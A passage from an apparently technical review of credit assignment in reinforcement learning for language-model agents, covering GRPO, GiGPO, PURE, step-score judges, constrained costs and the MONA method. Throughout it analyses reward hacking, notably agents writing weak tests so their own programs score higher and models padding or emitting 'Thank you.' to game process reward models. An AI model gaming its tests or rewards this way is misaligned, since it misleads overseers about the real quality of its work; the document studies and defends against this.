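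There are many alternatives. Zhang counts 56 methods of dividing credit published between January 2024 and July 2026, 31 of which apply at least partly to agents. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), for example, gives each action its own advantage, so a model that selects bad evidence and then usefully discards some can get negative credit for the selection and positive credit for the discarding. GRPO itself has a version for step scores. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), it normalises the scores and then credits each token with the sum of the normalised scores from subsequent steps, so later rewards still count towards earlier actions.

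### Steps that cause the reward and steps that accompany it

If every token in a successful rollout gets positive credit, harmful steps get it too. *EP-GRPO* (2026) criticises GRPO for rewarding incorrect tokens in successful rollouts and penalising correct ones in failed rollouts. Yao and colleagues warn that an agent may learn that wrong tool calls are acceptable if the final answer is right. These criticisms are accurate for single updates, but over many updates, what the agent learns depends on whether the step helped to produce the reward.

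Schulman and colleagues provide a way to measure this, which they call the response function:

χ(l; s, a) = E[rₜ₊ₗ | s, a] − E[rₜ₊ₗ | s]

The response is how much taking action a in state s changes the expected reward l steps later. The discounted sum of these responses is the advantage. For weak tests, the response is −0.05 immediately and +0.25 one step later, which add up to the advantage of +0.2 found earlier.

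An incidental harmful step, unlike an instrumental one such as writing weak tests, does not affect the reward at any later step. If it does not affect its own reward either, its advantage is exactly zero, and so is the average credit it receives.

Small samples can still reinforce an action that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug and, in half of its attempts, also deletes an unrelated folder. In a group of eight rollouts, four succeed with a reward of 1 and four fail with a reward of 0, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. By chance, the agent deleted the folder in three of the successes and only one of the failures, so the update reinforces the deletion.

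| Action | Successes (+1 each) | Failures (−1 each) | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the folder | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Left it alone | 1 | 3 | −2 |

This update makes the deletion more likely, although the deletion contributed nothing to the successes. The next group could just as easily make it less likely. In a group with four successes and four failures, the deletion will be more common among the successes about 36 per cent of the time, more common among the failures another 36 per cent, and equally common in both the rest of the time. In a larger group of 64 rollouts, half of them successful, the typical change due to chance would be about a third as large as in a group of eight.

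These pushes don't always cancel out. After several that favour deletion, the agent may delete the folder in almost every rollout, leaving few rollouts without the deletion for comparison. If all eight rollouts in a group include it, their advantages add up to zero and the update no longer changes how likely it is. The agent could then keep deleting the folder needlessly, because doing so neither raises nor lowers the reward.

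A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so reinforcing an action in one task can also make it more likely in others. The calculation so far leaves this out, because it treats the probability of deleting this folder as separate from everything else the model does. In other tasks, deleting a folder of outdated build files may fix the problem. Training would then reinforce deletion for good reason, but the change could carry over to tasks where deletion is useless or harmful. An incidental step can therefore become more likely on average, even with unlimited samples.

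Mishra and colleagues suggest that GRPO reinforces successful sequences as whole units. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so each rollout contributes one number multiplied by one direction for the whole sequence. They measured these contributions while training a model with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using groups of two, four or eight rollouts. For every group size, the contributions lay mostly along about two directions. The experiment did not directly test whether GRPO reinforces whole sequences, and the tasks had no tool calls or intermediate responses.

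### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Uniform credit can make training unstable as well as imprecise. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) reports that agents trained with it on puzzles and a shopping task often reached a useful policy and then lost it. One remedy is to compare the agent's actions on different occasions in the same situation. Doing this directly would mean trying several new actions from every state, which takes too much computation. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a way to make the comparison with less computation.

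Their method starts with a normal GRPO group of rollouts. It finds states that occur more than once, such as the same page of search results, and collects the actions the agent took there. For each action, it calculates the discounted sum of rewards from that point on and compares it with the average for the same state. It adds the result, called a step advantage, to the usual advantage for the whole rollout. Over 65 per cent of states recurred in their training runs, and the extra calculation took about half a second per iteration, compared with 363 seconds for everything else.

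Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping agent. In one rollout, the agent opens the wrong item from a results page, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. In another, it moves from the same results page to the next one and fails. Of these three choices, opening the right item ranks highest, opening the wrong item ranks second because success came later, and moving to the next page ranks last.

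The method can still reinforce a mistake if the agent happens to recover from it. In this example, if γ is about 0.7 or higher, the wrong item scores above the average of these three choices. The update would then make the mistake more likely, though it would reinforce the correct choice more.

The reported gains are large. Feng and colleagues used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. *STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) later built on GiGPO. It identifies steps where the model's uncertainty is unusual for the state and adds a reward there for making more use of the goal and the earlier history. The table gives success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

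| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| STAPO | 92.2% | 69.0% |

With a model of 7 billion parameters, GiGPO raised success from 77.6 to 90.8 per cent on ALFWorld and from 66.1 to 72.8 per cent on WebShop. Each of its results is an average of three training runs. The GRPO and GiGPO figures in *STAPO* match the earlier ones exactly, so Qi and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. That makes the last row of the table a weaker comparison than the first two.

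Yao and colleagues reduce sampling further, to only one new rollout per task. They estimate how good a state is from the results of recent attempts that passed through it, and report that their approach matches or beats strong group-based methods.

All these methods depend on recognising when two states are the same. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that identical states may be hard to find in complex environments, and GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO if none recur. Zhang adds that matching text may not be enough, because the text can leave out something that affects the result. Suppose an agent deletes outdated caches and keeps good ones, the log doesn't record which caches were outdated, and every attempt succeeds. Perhaps deleting the outdated caches was necessary and deleting a good one would have done no harm. Or perhaps the outdated caches were harmless and deleting a good one would have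 ruined the attempt. The log would be the same in both cases, so developers can't even tell from it whether deletion deserves positive or negative credit. They could find out by restoring the complete state and trying both actions, but that isn't always possible.

### What more accurate credit does to a harmful first step

Comparing rollouts from the same state would not have corrected the eight-rollout example. If the deletion is the first step, all eight rollouts start in the same state, so the comparison uses the same eight results as GRPO. More rollouts would help, and so would an accurate critic. The critic would predict the same chance of success whether or not the folder was still there, so with λ = 0 the deletion would get no credit in any rollout. Luck in the later steps would affect only the credit for those steps.

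The same improvement makes training reinforce weak tests more reliably. With an accurate critic, their advantage is +0.2 in every rollout. GiGPO also gives them more credit than GRPO does. In the group of four, weak tests get +1 for the rollout and another +1 for their advantage over careful tests from the same starting point. With Feng and colleagues' equal weighting, the total is +2. The program that follows gets only the rollout's +1, because no alternative from the same state did better or worse. This credit assignment is correct, because the tests are the reason for the higher return.

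Better credit assignment therefore makes an agent less likely to learn harmful steps that merely accompany success, and more likely to learn harmful steps that produce it. This conclusion rests on the arithmetic, since ALFWorld and WebShop measure task completion and do not test for harmful first steps. It applies to methods that estimate an action's effect on the full return, not to per-decision reward.

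### Reinforcement without a desire for reward

None of these updates requires the agent to know that a reward exists. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people often confuse the claim that training strengthens behaviour that led to reward with the claim that the trained agent wants reward. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment are about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it has never been reinforced for trying to press it.

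Turner answers the objection that training selects agents that obtain high rewards by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the goal or disposing of rubbish. He also rejects the appeal to theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, because a real agent tries only a small part of what it could do, whereas value iteration will find a huge reward even on the other side of the world.

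Turner limits the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used successor that usually has a critic. He accepts that agents may come to value reward to some degree, and says he has not analysed how starting from a pretrained language model affects the argument. One commenter on the essay agreed that trained policies are probably not pure optimisers, but doubted the essay's conclusions because developers use gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward.

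Turner's distinction changes the explanation of a harmful first step more than the arithmetic. A coding agent can learn to write weak tests without planning to raise its score. If it writes some by chance and gets a higher return, it becomes more likely to write them again. In the previous section's tabular example, value iteration was certain to find the harmful action, whereas a policy-gradient agent has to try it first. Needing to try an action first would protect against elaborate strategies that the agent never attempts, but it offers little protection against weak tests, which a language model may already write sometimes.

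The distinction also affects what to expect after training. An agent that had learned a habit of writing weak tests might keep writing them in a project where nobody scores the program. An agent that wanted a high score would write careful tests once it realised that only their quality counted. The same sequence of updates could in principle produce either agent, so a developer cannot tell from the rewards alone which one they have trained.

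## Scoring every step and still adding the scores

A developer who wants to discourage a bad first step can score that step directly instead of waiting for the result of the whole task. The usual tool is a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model gives one score to the complete response. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a process reward model reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and scores only the current step. But training usually adds the step scores together, so a low score for the first step is only one term in the total.

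Suppose an honest approach earns step scores of 0.9 and 0.5, while an approach with a visibly harmful first step earns 0.1 for that step and 1.5 for the next. The judge scored the harmful first step 0.8 lower than the honest one, but the totals are 1.4 for the honest approach and 1.6 for the harmful one, so an agent that maximises the sum learns to take the harmful first step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a structural bias of summed credit, because a model can make up for incorrect steps with a few high-scoring ones.

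### What the step scores measure

Liu and colleagues distinguish step labels that measure value, the chance that a solution continued from that point reaches the right answer, from labels that measure local correctness, whether the step itself is right.

Adding up the values of the steps counts the same forecast of success several times. A three-step solution with a 90 per cent forecast chance of eventual success at every step would total 2.7, while a ten-step solution with a 60 per cent chance would total 6. The agent would learn to write longer solutions that fail more often.

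Correctness scores avoid that particular mistake, and a developer can also choose a scale that limits compensation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of the estimated probability that the step is correct. This is never above zero, so a later step can't offset an earlier low score with a positive one. But a worse first step can still lead to a higher total if it makes the later step's score less negative. If the coding agent's scores were probabilities, careful tests would total log 0.9 + log 0.5 = −0.80 and weak tests would still score higher, at log 0.8 + log 1.0 = −0.22.

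An implementation detail can determine whether training adds the scores at all. *Back to the Definition* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that compares each step's score only with other responses' scores at the same position. The paper notes that, strictly speaking, a step's value should include discounted later rewards, and it treats the step's own score as an approximation. In the previous section's four coding rollouts, this version gives weak tests a first-step advantage of −1, while the version that adds later scores gives them about +1.07 if it normalises all eight step scores together.

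### PURE: crediting a step with the worst score that follows

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that adding up step scores is the main reason process reward models lead to reward hacking in training. Researchers who use these models to choose among finished solutions typically rank each solution by its lowest-scoring step, but in training they usually add up the discounted scores from the current step onwards (Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + …).

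Their method, PURE, brings the worst-step rule into training. If w is the step with the lowest score in a solution of n steps, then

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 for t > w

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, since those steps led to it. Later steps get no credit or blame. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues rescale the scores before the code adds them:

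rᵢ\* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how much extra weight the rescaling gives to low scores. As T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its score and all others become zero, so the sum equals the minimum. At a very high T, all steps have the same weight and the sum becomes the average. The experiments used T = 0.1.

One of their training examples shows how summing goes wrong. A model wrote a nine-step response, using the first three steps only to think about the problem and the other six to attempt a solution, with errors. The thinking steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, a total of 2.71, while the solution steps totaled −0.17. The response would therefore have scored higher if the model had stopped before the solution, and summed credit made the thinking steps more likely. With the rescaled scores, all nine steps became less likely, and the probability of the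 first incorrect step fell the most.

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The process reward model had been trained on human labels of whether each step was correct. With summed scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30 per cent, below the untrained model's 39.5 per cent. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the same five benchmarks.

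| Model | Before training | Checked answers only | Step scores only, minimum rule | Step scores and 10% checked answers, minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with step scores also needed about 30 per cent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The combined method had the best average, 53.3, largely because of one test, AMC23, on which it scored 82.5 per cent and the other two trained versions scored 60. On the other four tests, the averages of all three versions are within a point of each other. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect any later decline.

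There was a later decline when the process reward model was the only source of reward. At update 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the model's step scores went up. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run of that kind. They describe three forms of hacking:

- The model thinks about the problem and never solves it, which happens with summed credit.
- The model puts its whole response into one enormous step. This came from a baseline that penalised responses with more steps.
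- The model writes something irrelevant, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without knowing whether more will follow, and it gives these responses high scores.

The minimum rule fixes the first of these but not the irrelevant one-line response, because the minimum of a single score is that score, however inflated. The rule also gives the model no reason to continue, because an extra step can never raise the minimum. Cheng and colleagues found that checking a tenth of the final answers prevented this form of hacking.

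Checking answers also had a weakness. In a run that doubled the weight of the step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating the repetitive responses as wrong did not help much, because the model began repeating itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

Liu and colleagues are similarly cautious about the wider literature. Process reward models often help to select among finished solutions, but their benefit in reinforcement learning is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes work better.

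### Two harmful starts under the minimum rule

The PURE experiments used mathematics problems, which have no environment for an early step to alter. We can still use arithmetic to work out what the rule would do to a harmful first step.

| Choice | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest start, or careful tests | 0.9, 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Visibly harmful start | 0.1, 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
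| Weak tests | 0.8, 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Taking the minimum discourages the visibly harmful start, because no later score can raise the 0.1. But it still favours weak tests over careful ones, 0.8 to 0.5, because the judge finds little wrong with the weak tests and they inflate the program's score, which would otherwise have been the lowest. Measured against an average minimum of 0.65, the first step gets +0.15 for weak tests and −0.15 for careful ones. PURE changes how later scores enter the update for the first step but does not remove them.

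The rule protects against a harmful step only if that step scores below the worst step of the honest alternative. It therefore protects less on hard tasks, where honest work can score low. If the honest program passed only 5 per cent of the careful tests, its minimum would be 0.05, and even the visibly harmful start would score higher.

A plan that includes a good investment can also have a low minimum reward. The can-collecting robot earns 0 for recharging, so any plan that includes a recharge has a minimum of 0 or less. If the robot chose plans by their minimum, it would never recharge a low battery when it could earn 1 by waiting, however many cans it could collect after recharging.

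### Step judges in agent training

When an agent uses software or websites, a bad early step can change what comes later. In 2026, several groups trained such agents with judgements of individual steps, and most combined the judgements into one number for the whole trajectory.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, train computer-use agents, which operate programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Their judge scores the whole trajectory and sorts each step into one of nine classes with fixed scores. The reward is

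R = trajectory score + 2 × mean step score

GRPO turns this into a single advantage shared by every step, so the first step's update includes all the later scores. Using the mean instead of the sum removes the benefit of extra steps, but high scores on some steps can still make up for a low score on another. For example, weak tests still lead to a higher average score than careful tests, 0.9 against 0.7. Adding the step term raised success on test tasks in a presentation program from 33.6 to 38.8 per cent.

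Wan and colleagues also tried adding twice a step's own score to the shared reward. Leaving the trajectory score aside, the first step would get 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4 for weak tests and 1.4 + 1.8 = 3.2 for careful ones. Weak tests would still earn more, but the gap would shrink from 0.4 to 0.2. In their experiments, the change in test success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points across six settings, with no consistent gain.

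Scoring each step can help only if the judge recognises bad steps. On a benchmark with human labels for 5,634 steps, the 9-billion-parameter judge found 33 per cent of the bad steps, and 44.5 per cent of the steps it flagged were bad. The judge classifies steps after reading a timeline of the whole trajectory, so later events can influence the first step's score.

Safety training for tool-using agents often scores whole trajectories too. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) checks each trajectory against a list of criteria in four areas: tool choice, tool inputs, the response to the user, and helpfulness. A weighted average gives one score, which GRPO applies to the whole trajectory. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7 to 15.9 per cent, while function-calling accuracy fell from 83.7 to 79.5.

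With an average, a high score in one area can still offset a low score in another. Suppose the four areas have equal weights and scores from −1 to 1. A trajectory that scores −1 for an unsafe tool call and 1 in each of the other areas would average 0.5, the same as a safe refusal that didn't help the user. Loye and colleagues use different weights for harmful and harmless requests, and they give an area a penalty score when a trajectory violates one of its strict criteria, but the marks for the other areas still count.

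Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, rank trajectories instead. They point out that an agent that refuses at once and one that follows a malicious instruction before stopping may get similar scores, because both end in a refusal. Their judge compares four trajectories in pairs, and each trajectory earns 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. Ranking doesn't fix how much later success can offset early harm. But every step is still rewarded according to the result for the whole trajectory, so if the judge overlooks the harm, training can reinforce it. On a benchmark of malicious requests, the harm score fell from 0.18 to 0.09 for one model and rose from 0.06 to 0.09 for another. The second model had been refusing 43 per cent of harmless requests, and training cut this to 19 per cent.

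*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) trains search agents by normalising the step scores within each trajectory and adding them to a shared advantage for the final answer. A high score for a later step then makes an earlier step look worse by comparison. Weak tests would get −1 from their step score and +1 from the program's result, and the weight on the step scores would determine which counted more. *CM2* (2026), which uses checklists to train tool use, weights the items that a step could satisfy. It compares the step with the share of rollouts that satisfied each item at any point, so later steps have an influence at least through this comparison.

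*PRO-CUA* (2026) comes closest to a per-decision reward. Its judge reads the instruction, the history and one proposed action, then passes or fails it. GRPO compares several candidate actions using these grades alone. This resembles approval without summation, the subject of the next section. However, the grade is only pass or fail, so if the judge passed both careful and weak tests, the update would not favour either.

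| Method | How it combines judgements | Do later results enter a step's update? |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, main version | Mean step score plus trajectory score | Yes, equally for every step |
| Wan and colleagues, per-step variant | The same, plus the step's own score | Yes, with less relative weight |
| Loye and colleagues | Weighted average of criteria | Yes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Ranking of whole trajectories | Yes |
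| *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* | Normalised step scores plus final result | Yes |
| *CM2* | Weighted checklist items | Yes, at least through the comparison |
| *PRO-CUA* | Pass or fail for each proposed action | No |

Developers have a good reason to keep the final result in the update, because agents can learn to collect step scores without finishing the task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports this problem in video-editing agents. After update 30, the step rewards kept rising while the reward for the finished edit fell, because the agents went on gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 brought the average score back to 0.568, about the same as training on the final result alone (0.559). For the same reason, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step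 Rewards* (2025) recommends making credit for steps depend on final success.

PURE's checked answers also serve this purpose. All three remedies give the final result more influence over earlier steps. They work well when that result is reliable, but if a harmful first step can inflate it, they strengthen the incentive to take that step.

### Limits on total cost and on the cost of each step

Instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward, researchers in safe reinforcement learning often measure harm separately, as a cost. In a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), the agent maximises its return subject to a limit d on the expected total cost, which *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes as

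E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d

Reward can no longer compensate for harm, but low costs on some steps can still allow a high cost on another. A state-wise constraint instead requires the cost of every step to stay below a limit. An invented task with ten steps, no discounting, and a cost limit of either 5 in total or 1 per step illustrates the difference.

| Behaviour | Expected total cost | Largest cost of a step | Total limit of 5 | Limit of 1 per step |
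|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm of 4 at the start, then none | 4 | 4 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Minor cost of 0.6 at every step | 6 | 0.6 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Disaster of 100 in 4% of trajectories | 4 | 100 | Allowed | Forbidden |

A limit on the total makes sense for a resource. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, which must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The same overview describes limits on the probability that the total exceeds a threshold, which would catch a disaster that doesn't show up in the average.

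A limit on total harm works like an allowance. In an example from *SCPO* (2023), an agent has ten steps and a limit of 5, so it may take harmful actions until their total reaches 5 and must then stop. The proposed method adds the running total to the agent's state so that the agent doesn't have to guess when it has reached the limit. This helps the agent stay within the limit but doesn't stop it from using the whole allowance at the start.

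Enforcing a separate limit at every step takes a lot of computation, which grows almost with the cube of the number of steps, according to *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024). A method that needs less computation uses a result from *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), that limiting the largest violation in a trajectory is equivalent to limiting every step. The algorithm stores the highest cost so far and counts only increases above it. For example, costs of 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 give increases of 0.2, 0.5, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum of 0.9. Ordinary methods for sums can then enforce a limit on the maximum, much as PURE's rescaling lets ordinary code compute a minimum.

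The 2023 method only guarantees that the maximum step cost stays within the limit on average across trajectories. If that maximum were 20 in 4 per cent of trajectories and 0 in the rest, its expected value would be 0.8, which satisfies a limit of 1. The 2024 method instead aims to keep the maximum within the limit with high probability.

*FISAR* (2020) shows that a sum can also express a per-step limit if the cost is 1 for a step that breaks the limit and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the total cost is the number of violations, so a budget of zero forbids them all. A limit on the total is therefore a problem when costs are graded and the budget is large enough to allow a step with a severe cost.

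State-wise limits have an advantage over shortening the optimisation horizon, because the agent can still plan for later rewards. But like a fixed penalty, they work only against harm that the developer can recognise, and they may miss weak tests.

### When a learned score is an advantage

Many developers learn their scores from people, who choose the better of two short segments of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people add up the rewards within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people are more likely to judge how good the decisions were. In one of their examples, an agent loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. Two segments of two moves both earn −2, but in one the agent heads for the goal and in the other it makes the remaining route longer. Most people would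 presumably prefer the first.

If people choose this way, the learned score approximates the optimal advantage, which is the advantage under the best policy. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any other. An advantage already includes later rewards, so adding advantages up as if they were rewards would seem to count those later rewards twice.

Knox and colleagues prove that adding the scores does no harm if they are exact. The best available score in every state is zero, so the best possible total from any state is also zero. Suppose a reviewer who wants a working program gives weak tests an advantage of −0.4. No later score can raise the total after weak tests above −0.4, while careful tests can lead to a total of 0. An agent that maximises the sum therefore chooses the same actions as one that looks only at the present score, whatever the discount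 factor.

Errors in the learned scores break this agreement. Suppose weak tests still score −0.4 and careful tests 0, but the model wrongly gives +0.5 to the best program written after weak tests. The total is then +0.1 for weak tests and 0 for careful tests, so the agent that adds scores chooses weak tests. An agent that picks the highest score at each step still writes careful tests.

The scores can be wrong even when human answers are consistent. Comparisons between segments of equal length depend only on the difference between their total scores, so adding the same constant to every step's score fits the data equally well. A constant of +0.1 would reward an agent for every extra step, so it might never finish, while −0.1 would push it to end the task as soon as possible. Knox and colleagues predicted that an agent would avoid finishing if some loop had a positive total and would seek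 to finish if every loop had a negative one. Results from 1,080 runs in small grid worlds supported the prediction. Including segments that continue after the end of the task, with zero reward, moved the best scores closer to zero but did not fully correct them.

This offers a different explanation for a common practice in training chatbots. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 optimised each response for its own score without adding the scores of later turns, which amounts to setting γ = 0 across the conversation. Knox and colleagues call this choice unexplained if the scores are rewards. If they are advantages, choosing the response with the highest score is correct, and adding scores across turns would introduce the errors just described.

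An advantage also depends on the reviewer's beliefs about what will happen next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and prefers that it move left, wrongly believing that leaving a grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. An agent that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and treats the preference as a correct advantage, infers that the person values being on the left. Similarly, a reviewer who wrongly thinks a few simple tests are enough could teach an agent to value weak tests for their own sake.

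Marklund and Van Roy propose modeling the person's choice as based on the reward within the segment plus the person's forecast of what will follow. The agent learns the two parts separately and keeps only the reward. They prove that, under two assumptions about how people form preferences, this reward matches the person's long-term goals even if the forecast is wrong. The agent still has to add up the rewards again to pursue those goals, so an early step that interferes with how later rewards are measured can still raise the agent's total.

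## Rewarding each step alone, guided by an overseer's foresight

When training adds up rewards, an agent can benefit from a first step that distorts later rewards. A developer can remove that benefit by training each step only on its own score. But the agent then has no reason to accept a loss now for a gain later. The can-collecting robot, for example, would never recharge, because waiting earns more at that moment. An overseer can supply the missing foresight by judging how useful each action looks for the rest of the task.

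### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an agent of this kind in 2014. In his essay, reproduced in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent named Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating. No other way of choosing would earn better ratings, but Arthur's choices are not always optimal, because he has no reason to take an action whose good consequences Hugh can't anticipate. Christiano later included the essay in *Iterated Amplification* (2018), a series on his approach to alignment.

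Rating each action does not help much if training adds up the ratings. An agent might take a first action that its overseer rates poorly because that action leads the overseer to rate later ones more generously. MONA, a method Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2025, prevents this by crediting each action only with its own reward and the overseer's approval of it.

David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that the team had set out to study "process supervision", a term some people had used for exactly this approach. By the time of the interview, Lindner said, the term usually meant rewarding individual steps while still optimising their sum, as many of the methods in the previous section do. He also said that the response-by-response training of chatbots is already close to MONA.

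### Two objectives side by side

Ordinary RL and MONA differ in what the agent's action at step i should maximise. In the table, r(i) is the reward for step i and E is an average over what might happen next.

| Method | Quantity to maximise at step i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | r(i) + E[γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + …], up to the end of the task |
| Myopic optimisation alone | r(i) |
| MONA | rᴵ(i) + rᴬ(i) |

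MONA's first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward from the environment. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Lindner told Filan that the immediate reward is often zero for intermediate steps because the agent has not achieved anything yet. A developer can also collect a single score that combines the two.

The can-collecting robot shows how approval can replace later rewards. Suppose its battery is low, two steps remain, and an overseer expects it to collect four cans after recharging and to earn about 0.5 after waiting. If the overseer gives those numbers as approval, adding them to the immediate rewards makes recharging worth 0 + 4 = 4 and waiting worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Ordinary RL would calculate the same action values, but from the cans the robot later collected instead of the overseer's forecast.

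In the coding example, the judge's score for the tests can act as approval, so a MONA agent learns to write careful tests. Its summed reward is 1.4, compared with the 1.8 available with weak tests, so it would look worse to anyone who judged it by that sum.

Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping, but it has a different effect when each step is trained separately. In the earlier shaping example, the reward at the second step cancelled the bonus for careful tests. MONA leaves the second step's reward out of the update for the first step, so the bonus keeps its effect.

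They also prove two results about what good approval can achieve. If the approval equals the later reward that an optimal policy would earn, the MONA objective matches the Bellman equation, and the agent acts optimally. If it equals the later reward that a particular expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it chooses the best action for the present step assuming the expert will take over afterwards. An agent that could do this at every step would improve on the expert's choices, which perfect imitation would only match.

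"Optimally" here refers to the reward as measured. If an overseer's approval perfectly forecast the coding agent's scores, the agent would again have an incentive to write weak tests, as it did earlier under shaping with the best available returns. MONA's safety therefore depends on approval that reflects what the overseer understands and wants, rather than an accurate forecast of the score.

The method requires only a small change to a policy-gradient algorithm. The researchers cut each rollout into one-step episodes, added the approval if the reward did not already include it, and ran the usual update. The multiplier for the first action then contains only the first score, as in the "first reward only" row of the earlier table on policy gradients.

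### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to state more exactly what MONA removes. Arrows in the diagram show how a decision affects states and rewards. Some of the rewards are marked as utilities, meaning that the agent's objective includes them. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could obtain more utility by controlling that thing directly.

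Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility.

Under ordinary RL, the coding agent's first decision has two such paths:

- first decision → tests → score for the tests
- first decision → tests → program → score for the program

Both scores are utilities, so the agent has an incentive to influence everything on both paths, including the program's score, which it can raise by making the tests easy. Under MONA, weak tests still raise the program's score, so the second causal path still exists. But that score is not a utility for the first decision, so the path does not lead to anything that decision should maximise.

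The theorem extends this to tasks of any length. At step i, an ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from that step to the end, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the state that its action immediately produces, the immediate reward, and the approval for that action.

Because its reward includes the overseer's approval, a MONA agent still has an incentive to make its present action look better to the overseer than it is. But it has no incentive to influence the overseer, or change anything else, so that later actions get higher approval.

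The theorem also concerns only what the objective rewards. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a trained agent could still carry out a harmful plan, even with perfect optimisation. The first step might earn high approval for reasons unrelated to the hack, and the rest of the hack might then be short enough to earn a high reward in one step. The researchers argue, but do not prove, that in real environments such accidents are much less dangerous than training that searches for the hack, because long-term strategies that look good and turn out badly are hard to find by chance.

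### Writing tests for the agent's own program

The team tested MONA on two language-model tasks and one gridworld. The language-model tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode. Both methods used the same step rewards and differed only in whether the second reward counted in the update for the first step.

In the first task, the agent reads a Python problem in plain language, writes ten tests and then writes a program. A separate, frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash judges the tests. Each test gets 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is. The judge's instructions do not mention how much of the problem the tests cover. The program's reward is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. To measure how good the programs really were, the researchers ran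 them on separate tests not used in training.

The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini was so good at such problems that training would not have improved it, so they told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions. They believe this subtly affected exploration. Without the prompt, the agent trained with ordinary RL still learned the hack, while the MONA agent learned nothing new.

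Across ten runs of each method, ordinary RL achieved the higher measured reward and MONA wrote the better programs. Farquhar and colleagues describe how the gap developed:

- After 300 to 400 updates, both agents were making fewer obvious mistakes, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem asked for a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary RL agent tested it only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences and single letters.
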